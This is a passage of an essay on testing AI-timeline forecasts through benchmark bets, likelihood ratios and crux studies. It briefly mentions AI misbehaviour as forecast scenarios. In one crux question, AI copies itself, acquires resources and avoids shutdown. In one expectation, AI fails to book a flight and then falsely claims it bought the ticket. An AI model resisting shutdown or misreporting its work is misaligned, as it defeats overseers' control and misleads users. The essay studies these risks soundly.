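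A forum reader who looked back after about three years counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as passed and only the two real-world ones, dishes and driving, as not yet passed. That fairly describes what AI could do, but the written criteria are harder to satisfy. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) checked part of the answer key and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A system that answers correctly will lose marks where the key is wrong, so a virology score above 80% would be a reason to suspect that the system had memorised wrong answers.

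Companies moved from APPS to newer programming tests, so a published score of the required kind is hard to find, although the best models of 2025 were very strong at competition programming. Barnett had raised this possibility in a comment on Manifold's prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He wrote that he would probably lose unless something strange happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet.

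The two halves of the compute milestone, a billion dollars and 10³⁰ operations, are very unequal. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A billion dollars then buys about 333 million hours, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 2,000 times less than 10³⁰. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, probably the largest training run of 2025, was also about 5 × 10²⁶. The 10³⁰ half was never close to being met, so the verdict would depend on the exact rental price and the adjustment for inflation.

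Even the success on MATH is open to doubt, because the bet excluded results from systems that had trained on test questions, and nobody outside Google can check whether Gemini had. If a strict judge had rejected every score that couldn't be checked, the olympiad would have been the only clear success. Barnett and Besiroglu could then have argued that they had won, though Barnett had said that kind of victory wouldn't interest him.

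### Robots that load and unload dishes

Dishes were also one of the two answers Yudkowsky got from his panel in 2017, and that milestone is still the one of the seven that best supports people who expected slow progress.

In September 2025, the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher (Red Hot Cyber, *Figure 02, the robot that loads the dishwasher with precision*, 2025). It gave a much fuller demonstration on 27 January 2026, less than four weeks after the deadline. A newer version of the robot walked to the dishwasher, unloaded it, put the dishes into cabinets, reloaded it and started it again (Ngo, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, 2026). The robot performed 61 separate actions in four minutes, and Figure says nobody intervened.

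An earlier date wouldn't have helped, because Figure gave no error rate. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* adds that the dishes were plastic, that Figure didn't say how many attempts the video took, and that nobody knows how the robot would perform in another kitchen.

A robot's makers would need about 299 consecutive error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of trials, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At four minutes each, the trials would take about 20 hours, plus the time to reset the kitchen. A company that wants to sell household robots has good reason to publish such a result if it can get one, so the missing figures are some evidence that the robot wasn't yet that reliable.

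Robots for sale or hire don't appear to meet the standard either. In *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, Merritt (2026) reported in February that a 1X robot meant for chores such as unloading the dishwasher still needed help. By August, some households in San Francisco could hire a robot to clean for $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that its chores include vacuuming, wiping kitchen counters and taking out the trash, and that experts expected wider adoption to take years.

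The best published figures are for folding towels. The French company Gobano says that its robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that it worked at 68% of a person's rate, so each towel took about 47% longer. If the bet's limits for dishes were applied to towels, this robot would meet the limit of 1% errors but not the limit of 20% extra time. It also handled only one kind of object, in one place. DeGeurin mentions that the home robot Neo does laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it, which the bet's criteria would probably not allow.

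The driving milestone remained unmet, but it was a poor measure of whether AI could drive, because one company's engineering or reporting could keep it unmet for years. Tesla's published safety figures cover cars with a driver ready to take over, so they leave out the mistakes that the driver prevented, which the bet required Tesla to count. A reader had asked in 2022 why the milestone mentioned only Tesla, when another company such as Waymo might get there first. By 2025 Waymo was running taxis with no driver in several American cities, but the milestone did not cover them, whatever their exact error rate.

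### Neutral milestones and weak ones

Barnett defended the choice of benchmarks as "fairly neutral markers" between two views of how AI will develop. People who expect a fast takeoff think an AI that can improve its own code could go from modest abilities to superintelligence before it has much effect on the economy. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI will first take over a wide range of work. A bet on economic growth would be unfair to the first group, who might see no growth before superintelligence arrives, but both groups expect AI to do well on benchmarks before AGI.

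This makes the benchmarks neutral, but also makes success on them weak evidence. If everyone expects a milestone before AGI, reaching it shows that one obstacle is gone, but not whether AGI is two years away or thirty. Several critics raised this at the time. One argued that anybody who gave even odds of two such achievements by 2026 already had short timelines. Barnett disagreed, and wrote that AI would pass each benchmark well before AGI. He had watched AI do well on many benchmarks since 2012, and each time people had invented a harder one.

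Other critics said some milestones weren't necessary, because an AI could attack financial systems and computer-operated weapons without being able to stack plates. The original alarm's writer had imagined a system with extraordinary skill at software but not much better understanding of the physical world than existing models had. In that scenario, the writer thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely to be met, though the mathematics milestones were also plausible. Barnett said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes and cars couldn't drive themselves well.

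If none of the seven had happened by 2026, Barnett could reasonably have said that AGI wasn't close, at least to people who agreed that it would need most of these abilities. But when several did happen, he didn't have to give up his long timelines, because he had never claimed that the seven would take as long as AGI.

After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now accept the original warning and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that "AGI" was being used for two different forecasts. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved in two years from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, defines the second event as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something of similar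 importance. He put that event as late as 2047 partly because regulation might slow AI down, and no mathematics benchmark can test whether it will.

So the critics were right that losing the bet didn't refute long timelines, but it did count against Barnett's and Besiroglu's narrower view of how fast AI would improve on difficult-looking tests. Barnett accepted this on Manifold, where he said he would probably lose because his timelines had been too long and he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

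### Why the first tasks to fall look easy afterwards

Yudkowsky points out that the first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, which he calls a form of adverse selection. This applies to every list of this kind.

Suppose experts think that each of five tasks is ten years away, and the true times are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years. Their estimates are right on average, but a machine does the first task six years early, and anyone who examines that task will find that it was easier than people thought. It would be a mistake to conclude that the other four will also come six years early. On average, they will take 11.5 years from the start, longer than the experts estimated.

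Now suppose that AI progresses twice as fast as the experts assumed, so that machines first do the five tasks after 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 and 8 years. Again, the first success comes early and somebody can explain that the task was easy. But after eight years machines have done all five, compared with two in the slower case. A run of early successes is therefore much stronger evidence of fast progress than a single one, which is weak evidence.

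Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for one milestone to happen, which protected them against overrating the difficulty of one task but not of several. In his retrospective, Barnett found a fault in six of the seven milestones, and all but one or two of the faults made the milestone easier than he had intended. Carelessness could explain this, since he hadn't inspected the tests. But when almost every task turns out to be easier than expected, the forecaster should also consider whether they underestimated AI.

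Yudkowsky also considered how a machine had succeeded. AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, seemed to him to use fairly general learning methods, so he took its victory more as a sign that those methods would go further than expected than as a lesson about Go. By this standard, success on MATH should count for more than Barnett first allowed, because Minerva was a general language model with extra training, and later general models did better still, with no program written for particular kinds of problem.

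### Fair lessons and moved goalposts

A sceptic who says "that task turned out to be easy" may be learning from the result or avoiding it. If the only evidence that the task was easy is that a machine did it, then no success can ever count against the sceptic. Barnett had better evidence. He had read the problems, and anyone else could have read them too, before any machine solved them.

It also matters whether the sceptic will name a harder test. The bettor who disagreed with Barnett about MATH offered him a second bet at the same odds, using a test that better represented what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined because he knew of no other good dataset and didn't want to spend time looking for one. That was a reasonable way to limit his losses, but it left his explanation for the failed test untested.

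A statement written beforehand makes this much easier to judge. In 2022 a sceptic might have written:

> If an AI system scores above 90% on MATH before 2026, I will move my median date for AGI from 2060 to 2050. I will move it by only two years if a mathematics teacher who hasn't seen the system's answers judges that more than half of the problems need only a standard method, or if the system scores over ten points lower on new problems that students find equally hard. If I use either exception, I will name a harder test within a month.

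The exceptions cover easy tasks and leaked answers, which are two of the ways a proxy can fail. If the teacher had agreed with Barnett that about 80% of the problems were routine, he could have used the first exception, and nobody could have accused him of inventing it after the result. He would also have had to offer the other side a new test. A sceptic who had written no exception for easy problems would have had to move their estimate by the full ten years or admit to changing the rules.

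Before Minerva's result, Barnett had written that AI would pass every benchmark on the list well before AGI, so he didn't make up that view to excuse his defeat. But he never wrote down how much each success would change his views.

People who expect AGI soon also need to commit in advance to which milestones matter. Otherwise they can dismiss a failed milestone afterward, for example by deciding that dishes were only ever a problem of robot hardware. The original alarm avoided this because it specified in 2022, before the results were known, which milestones the short-timelines scenario did and didn't require.

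### Ability and economic effect

Benchmarks test what AI can do in artificial conditions. Figures on jobs and revenue give some evidence of whether it can do real work. They are public, no company can train a model on them, and people care about them for their own sake, but they also depend on many things besides ability.

A dispute in June 2026 shows the problem. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A reader replied that if this happened, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of 2027. The reader said that since Alexander gave it a 25% chance, he ought to accept a bet that would win him $3,000 if that happened and lose him $1,000 if it didn't.

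The offer replaced a claim about what AI could do with one about what employers would do. Alexander had already separated the two in his post. He defined the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of these jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gave a 25% chance that it would be less than three years and a 50% chance that it would be less than ten. Another reader multiplied 0.25 by 0.25 to get about a one in sixteen chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge work by 2030. This estimate is rough because it treats the two events as independent and leaves out cases such as AGI in 2028 followed by two years of diffusion. But it shows that Alexander could turn down the bet without contradicting himself.

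The reader then proposed a bet on a smaller effect, a 5% fall in jobs by the end of 2027, since AI taking over half of all jobs in ten years would mean about 5% a year. Others answered that the change might come in bursts, with little happening for several years. One commenter, apparently Alexander himself, doubted that employment would collapse at all, since AI already wrote more than 90% of code and the market for programmers had barely changed. Automating most of a job can make the remaining part more valuable, and firms may hire more people to do it.

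The bet on employment could therefore give the wrong verdict in two of four cases:

| | Knowledge employment collapses | Knowledge employment holds up |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do 90% of the jobs** | Alexander wins, and was right | Alexander loses, but was right |
| **AI can't do them** | Alexander wins because of a recession, say, but was wrong | Alexander loses, and was wrong |

He gave AGI, as he defined it, a one-in-four chance of arriving on time, so "right" here means only that it did. A reader suggested looking for unemployment and productivity rising together, to make the bottom-left case less likely. An ordinary recession raises unemployment without the same rise in output per worker.

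Some people think the gap between ability and effect is mostly an excuse. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) calls slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". It argues that every job involves a hundred small tasks a day that need judgement and knowledge of the situation, and that these tasks vary by person and by day. On this view, AI that could do a job would spread quickly, so weak effects are good evidence of weak ability. Alexander's critic seems to have assumed something similar. Government offices are a problem for this argument, at least in the short run. One reader who worked in or near the public sector could use only an approved chatbot at work, and saved half an hour on a task by opening Claude on a personal laptop, so the employer was blocking an ability that AI already had.

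A direct test of Alexander's claim would be expensive but possible. A referee could draw 50 knowledge-work jobs at random, with common jobs more likely to come up, and give an AI system three months in each with the same access and training as a new employee. The system would pass a job if the manager rated its work at least as good as the average employee's. With 50 jobs and a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the trial could easily distinguish 90% from 60%, but not from 85%.

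In a comment on his essay for Forethought, Ord mentions fully remote jobs that people might reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. An AI could fail in those jobs however capable it was. He uses the example to argue that the most measurable definition isn't always the best one to forecast.

Revenue is even easier to count than jobs, but it can be a worse measure of ability. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the forum users Remmelt and Marcus (not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus) agreed that a crash would mean at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, or a quarter by the end of 2026 in which Nvidia earned less than $8.5 billion from data centres. Anyone with the companies' accounts can settle the bet. But revenue could fall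 in a price war even as models improved, or rise because AI was fashionable even if models didn't improve. Revenue suits this bet because Remmelt and Marcus were disagreeing about the market.

Effects are also the right test for the growth part of Barnett's forecast. He wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it made the world economy grow by 30% a year. Someone with that view could have bet in 2022 that AI would pass most of the benchmarks by 2026 and that growth would not reach 30% by then, with a good chance of winning both bets.

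## Whether the two sides expect different results

Even a precisely worded claim tested on a well-chosen task won't help settle a disagreement if both sides expect the same result. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups who disagree about the danger from AI to forecast a milestone in AI coding. The median member of the worried group gave it a 65% chance of happening by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 70%. These forecasts are so close that the outcome will hardly favour either group.

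### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the probability of the result under one view divided by its probability under the other, so a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The worried group gave AI a 65% chance of reaching the coding milestone, and the sceptics gave it 70%. The ratio of the worried group's probability to the sceptics' is therefore 65/70, or 0.93, if AI reaches the milestone, and 35/30, or 1.17, if it doesn't.

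To update on a result, an observer multiplies the odds between the two views by the likelihood ratio. For views *A* and *B* and a result *R*:

$$\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(B\mid R)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(R\mid B)}$$

Suppose people with short timelines give a 60% chance that an AI-run shop makes a profit by the end of 2028, and people with long timelines give it 20%. An observer who trusts both views equally starts at odds of 1:1. If the shop makes a profit, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, which moves the observer to 3:1, or 75% for short timelines. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, which moves the observer to 1:2, or 33%.

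The observer can write down what they will believe after each result before anybody opens the shop. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal their present belief. Here the observer gives a profit a 40% chance, and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% ≈ 50%. If the average were higher or lower, the observer would already expect their opinion to move in that direction, and should move it now.

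This rule is useful for checking what people say would change their minds. Imagine a sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and a profitable AI shop a 20% chance. The sceptic says a profit would raise the AGI estimate to 30% but a loss would leave it at 10%. These numbers are inconsistent, because a loss should lower the estimate to 5%.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the pace of AI with Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress. The only clear disagreement they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022 Christiano quoted the exchange and set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

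Yudkowsky had said his probability was "at least 16%" and that he would need to look into the matter before saying how much higher. Christiano started below 4%. After looking up past problems and the scores needed for medals, he raised his probability for gold to 8%, because four correct answers out of six are sometimes enough and an AI could get lucky in any of four years. He kept his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky never gave a higher number, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

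Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding another forecast they disagreed on. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought were likelier in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or somebody spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he thought the $10 trillion model would come only after people had already faced the main danger from AI. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too would risk being badly wrong, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Christiano later said that each of them had spent a few hours thinking about the olympiad forecasts.

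In July 2024 an AI system reached silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Christiano had said beforehand that a silver or bronze would not change his view. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

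Two details left some doubt about whether this met the terms. Christiano's version required an AI built before the olympiad that could win gold under "time controls etc." of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for machines. OpenAI kept to the time limits. It had not published the AI before the first day, as the Grand Challenge's rules also asked, but Yudkowsky had objected to that rule in 2021 and claimed only that the technical capability would exist. The deadline was also unclear, since both men had at some point said "end of 2025". On Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, under which the AI had to exist before the olympiad. OpenAI announced its result within days of the exam, so the difference hardly mattered. One reader doubted at first that the result counted, but the market resolved as "yes", and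 another reader reports that Christiano confirmed it.

The update for somebody who had trusted the two men equally is as follows:

| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Weight on Yudkowsky's view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 | 67% |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 0.91 | 48% |

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their reputations. Christiano described a win for Yudkowsky as worth one "bit" of credit, or a doubling of the odds, and a win for himself as worth an eighth of a bit.

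A reader thought that a doubling was far too much and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He had never worked in the field, neither man had thought very carefully about it, and observers had plenty of other evidence about both of them. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the two numbers reflect the men's deeper views about AI, and that otherwise both views imply 12%. The probability of gold is then 12.4% on Yudkowsky's view and 11.6% on Christiano's, a ratio of 1.07. A gold would raise the observer's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to just under 52%.

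Christiano also wrote that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25% to around 40%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, four years without it should have lowered the 25% only to 23.7%. He added that gold would raise his probability somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. In 2025, AI won gold, but no AI solved the hardest problem.

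He also said what the bet could not test. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so a gold medal wouldn't support one man's ideas about how intelligence works over the other's. The field had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, and so little investment that a sudden jump wouldn't refute his belief that progress is smooth where many people are competing. When the market resolved, one reader admitted to having lost track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

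Bits also let us compare questions in advance. If Yudkowsky's view was right, the expected evidence for it from this bet was about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), because the most likely result was no gold, which would have counted slightly against him. A question to which one side gives 60% and the other 40% would be expected to give 0.12 bits, more than twice as much, although either answer would be weak evidence by itself. Reaching odds of 8:1 would take about 26 independent questions of that kind. Christiano guessed that he and Yudkowsky would learn more by disagreeing about more likely events, and he wished they had more bets.

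### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a party's mind about the larger dispute. Two groups can expect different results from a test without having found a crux, if neither thinks the result matters much to that dispute.

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute is the most thorough search for cruxes about AI so far. It examined the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That dispute is partly about timelines, but also about whether AI would want to harm people and whether people could stop it. Both the sceptics and the worried participants thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median estimates of 90% and 88% respectively.

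Each group had eleven people. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in their fields, while the worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. They worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The two summarised each other's views and tried to invent cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

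This produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, and were then asked to spend about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

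They then scored every question in two ways. The "value of information" is how far the answer should be expected to move one person's estimate, taking into account how likely each answer is. The "value of discrimination" is how much closer together, or further apart, the answer should be expected to bring two people. Here are the median answers to five of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's risk estimate if yes / no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / no |
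|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the coding milestone | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% or more a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the lab | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
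| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

(Each figure is a median and may come from a different person, so the rows need not obey the averaging rule.)

The growth question is clear, and the two groups expected different answers, but the median person in either group wouldn't change their estimate of the risk whatever the answer was. Several participants said that 4% growth would not be extraordinary, since America reached it in the late 1990s, and they didn't see why it would make extinction more or less likely. The median person in either group also wouldn't change their estimate based on the answers to five other questions, including whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

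The question about METR did the most to bring participants' views closer together. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, some version of it was the most useful for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant.

Its effect was still small. The researchers call the pair in the middle of the ranking Blake and Yael. Yael gave catastrophe a 22.9% chance and Blake 0.2%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If METR reports the dangerous abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, and the gap will widen. If nobody reports them by the end of 2030, Yael will come down to 19.4%, Blake will barely move, and the gap will shrink to 19.2 points. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR will report the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%.

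So the question was expected to reduce disagreement mainly because nothing would happen and the worried side would become less worried. Both sides would move in the same direction by different amounts, whereas people often imagine that a crux makes the two sides meet in the middle.

The averaging rule explains part of this. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect at most a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics' expected updates therefore had to be tiny, however open-minded they were. Also, 2030 is 70 years before 2100, and the researchers never asked how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

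The most informative question for each group was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but the question doesn't identify that evidence. A change of mind in one group also might not influence the other. The median sceptic's estimate would stay the same if safety researchers halved theirs, and the question of whether safety researchers would do so was the one most likely to drive the two sides further apart.

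After eight weeks the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Argument seems to have caused little of even this slight convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after GPT-4. The groups don't seem to have disagreed because they misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's best arguments well. They did expect very different futures beyond 2030. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

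### Which camp forecast better

The institute recruited the sceptics from a larger tournament that it had run in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups. These are the probabilities that each had given to what actually happened in AI:

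| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65:1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But this assumes the results were independent, and they weren't, because better language models raised all four scores. Someone who counts all four as one surprise would multiply the odds by perhaps 2 to 4. Both groups were surprised, since even the experts gave these outcomes an average probability of only 25%.

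Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, despite their advantage on AI. On green technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also forecast almost twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and the real amount was a small fraction of either forecast. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on green technology.

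The institute had hoped that a good short-term record would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule of always predicting no change. On such questions, someone who always bets on the status quo can score as well as someone with deep insight.

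More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't, so the question will provide much evidence only if the outcome is the one both groups think improbable.

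Two sides can make similar forecasts for the next few months and very different ones for later years, because a small difference in growth rates takes years to have a large effect. The time-horizon forecasts by the institute's 2026 panel are an example. Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed that the 80% horizon would be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026, but they differed by two years on when it would reach eight hours. If we take the middle of each forecast year, the superforecasters' answers imply that the horizon will double about every 15 months after 2026, and the experts' answers imply about every 34 months.

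Someone who expects doublings to continue at the recent pace of one every four months should expect eight hours by about May 2027. If METR has enough long tasks to take a measurement in the middle of 2027, the result could therefore be strong evidence against either that forecast or the forecasts of both groups on the panel.

### What two opposed camps both expect

People who write about the speed of AI have had the same difficulty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kapoor, Carlini and one of the authors of *AI 2027* spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they didn't find any. That November the authors of both works and Carlini published a joint statement, Asterisk's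 *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which includes these expectations:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore the best human experts on every benchmark of ability in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3 as well.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. It might get distracted, fail, and then claim to have bought the ticket.
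- Strong AGI, which can do virtually everything as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply, probably won't arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently.

Neither side gains much from the benchmark scores, because both allowed for them. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 would have been a strong argument against Narayanan and Kapoor if they had ruled out such results, but they hadn't. They think that benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* agrees that scores exaggerate usefulness, but by less than Narayanan and Kapoor think, and it treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

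The agreement may be less complete than it looks, because much of the statement is about what is "possible" or wouldn't be "that surprising". Two people who give an event a 20% and an 80% chance can both agree that it is possible, yet if it happened, it would favor the second person's view by a likelihood ratio of 4. The workshop was looking for strong disagreements, but enough moderate ones could have been just as valuable. Finding those requires each side to write down probabilities.

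The *AI 2027* authors agreed to the third expectation "only barely", because their median dates for strong AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues gave roughly even odds of something similar before 2028. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views as much, the two sides no longer share this expectation either, and they now expect different things of the next year or so.

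The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains why the earlier forecasts were so similar. It places the biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor in whether, in the next two to ten years, AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that makes present limits irrelevant. Both sides expect steady progress and slow adoption before any such loop starts. Testing AI on ordinary office work during that period will probably do little to settle the disagreement, whereas measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would provide evidence about the loop.

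A reader of the joint statement suggested a case that might separate the two sides. Suppose AI does 60–70% of the work in AI research, including programming and running experiments, but people must still supply the new ideas. The reader asked whether the *AI 2027* authors would expect explosive progress at that point or only once AI could do everything. According to Asterisk, both sides think that automating part of research only shifts the bottleneck, so this case would favour neither unless progress then sped up dramatically.

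### Failing at an easy task

The argument is that an AI's failure at an easy task, such as booking a flight, is strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, while success is only weak evidence for it. In terms of likelihood ratios, nearly every system on the verge of AGI should pass, but so should most systems that are nowhere near it.

Whether this is right depends on the probabilities. Suppose someone gives AGI within two years a 30% chance and then sees the result of one test:

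| Kind of test | Chance of passing if AGI is near | Chance of passing if it isn't | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and AI close to AGI almost always passes | 99% | 90% | 32% | 4% |
| Easy, but AI close to AGI can still have odd gaps | 92% | 90% | 30% | 26% |
| Hard | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

The argument is strongest in the first row. The third row is the reverse case, and the olympiad bet was a test of that kind, because both sides thought success was unlikely, so success could change people's views much more than failure could.

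The second row shows what happens if AI's abilities are very uneven. The argument assumes that a machine close to matching people at everything will already have mastered what people find simple. The *AI 2027* authors reject this assumption for booking flights. They wouldn't be very surprised if AI still failed at it at the end of 2029, although one of them expected strong AGI by 2030 at the time. Strong AGI must by definition be able to book a flight, but the last gaps could close within months if AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rare errors to take much longer to remove, so they would see the same failure as good evidence that AGI is many years off. The two sides would therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as about timelines, and each needs to state its ratio before the test.

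Barnett made the same assumption when he expected robots to master dishwashing before AGI. The writer whose alarm he was answering didn't share that assumption, so for that writer, a failure at dishwashing would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The other half of the argument, that a pass is weak evidence, holds only if people with long timelines expected the AI to pass. Many tasks that are easy for people don't meet this condition. Yudkowsky asked the panel for an unimpressive task that the sceptic thought was almost certainly out of AI's reach. If a sceptic gives AI a 5% chance of passing such a task and someone with short timelines gives it 50%, a pass counts against the sceptic's view with a likelihood ratio of 10, however trivial the task looks.

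The failure also has to come from a serious attempt at a task that someone named beforehand. Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of a hundred easy tasks, independently of the others. Someone who looks through all hundred for a failure has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, and can then present it as proof that the system is hopeless. If both sides had agreed on a single task in advance, the system would fail it only 5% of the time.

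## Working back from a distant forecast to earlier tests

People who expect AGI soon often give a date for it but say little about the months before, so nobody can tell in the meantime whether the forecast is on track. Others can work backwards from the date by defining the endpoint precisely, asking what must already be true six or twelve months earlier if the forecast is right, and picking the milestones that the forecaster should expect but critics don't.

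If an event *E* can't happen without a milestone *M*, then

$$P(E)=P(M)\times P(E\mid M)$$

so nobody can consistently think the milestone less likely than the event. Suppose a forecaster gives *E* a 50% chance, and would give it 80% once *M* had happened. The forecaster must then give *M* 62.5%. A critic who gives *E* 6%, and would give it 60% after *M*, must give *M* 10%. If *M* doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.375, or 2.4, in the critic's favour. Waiting to see *E* itself fail would yield a ratio of only 0.94/0.5, or 1.9. The milestone therefore gives stronger evidence against the forecaster, and gives it sooner.

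### Making "powerful AI" precise

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That November, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to turn this forecast into something people could check.

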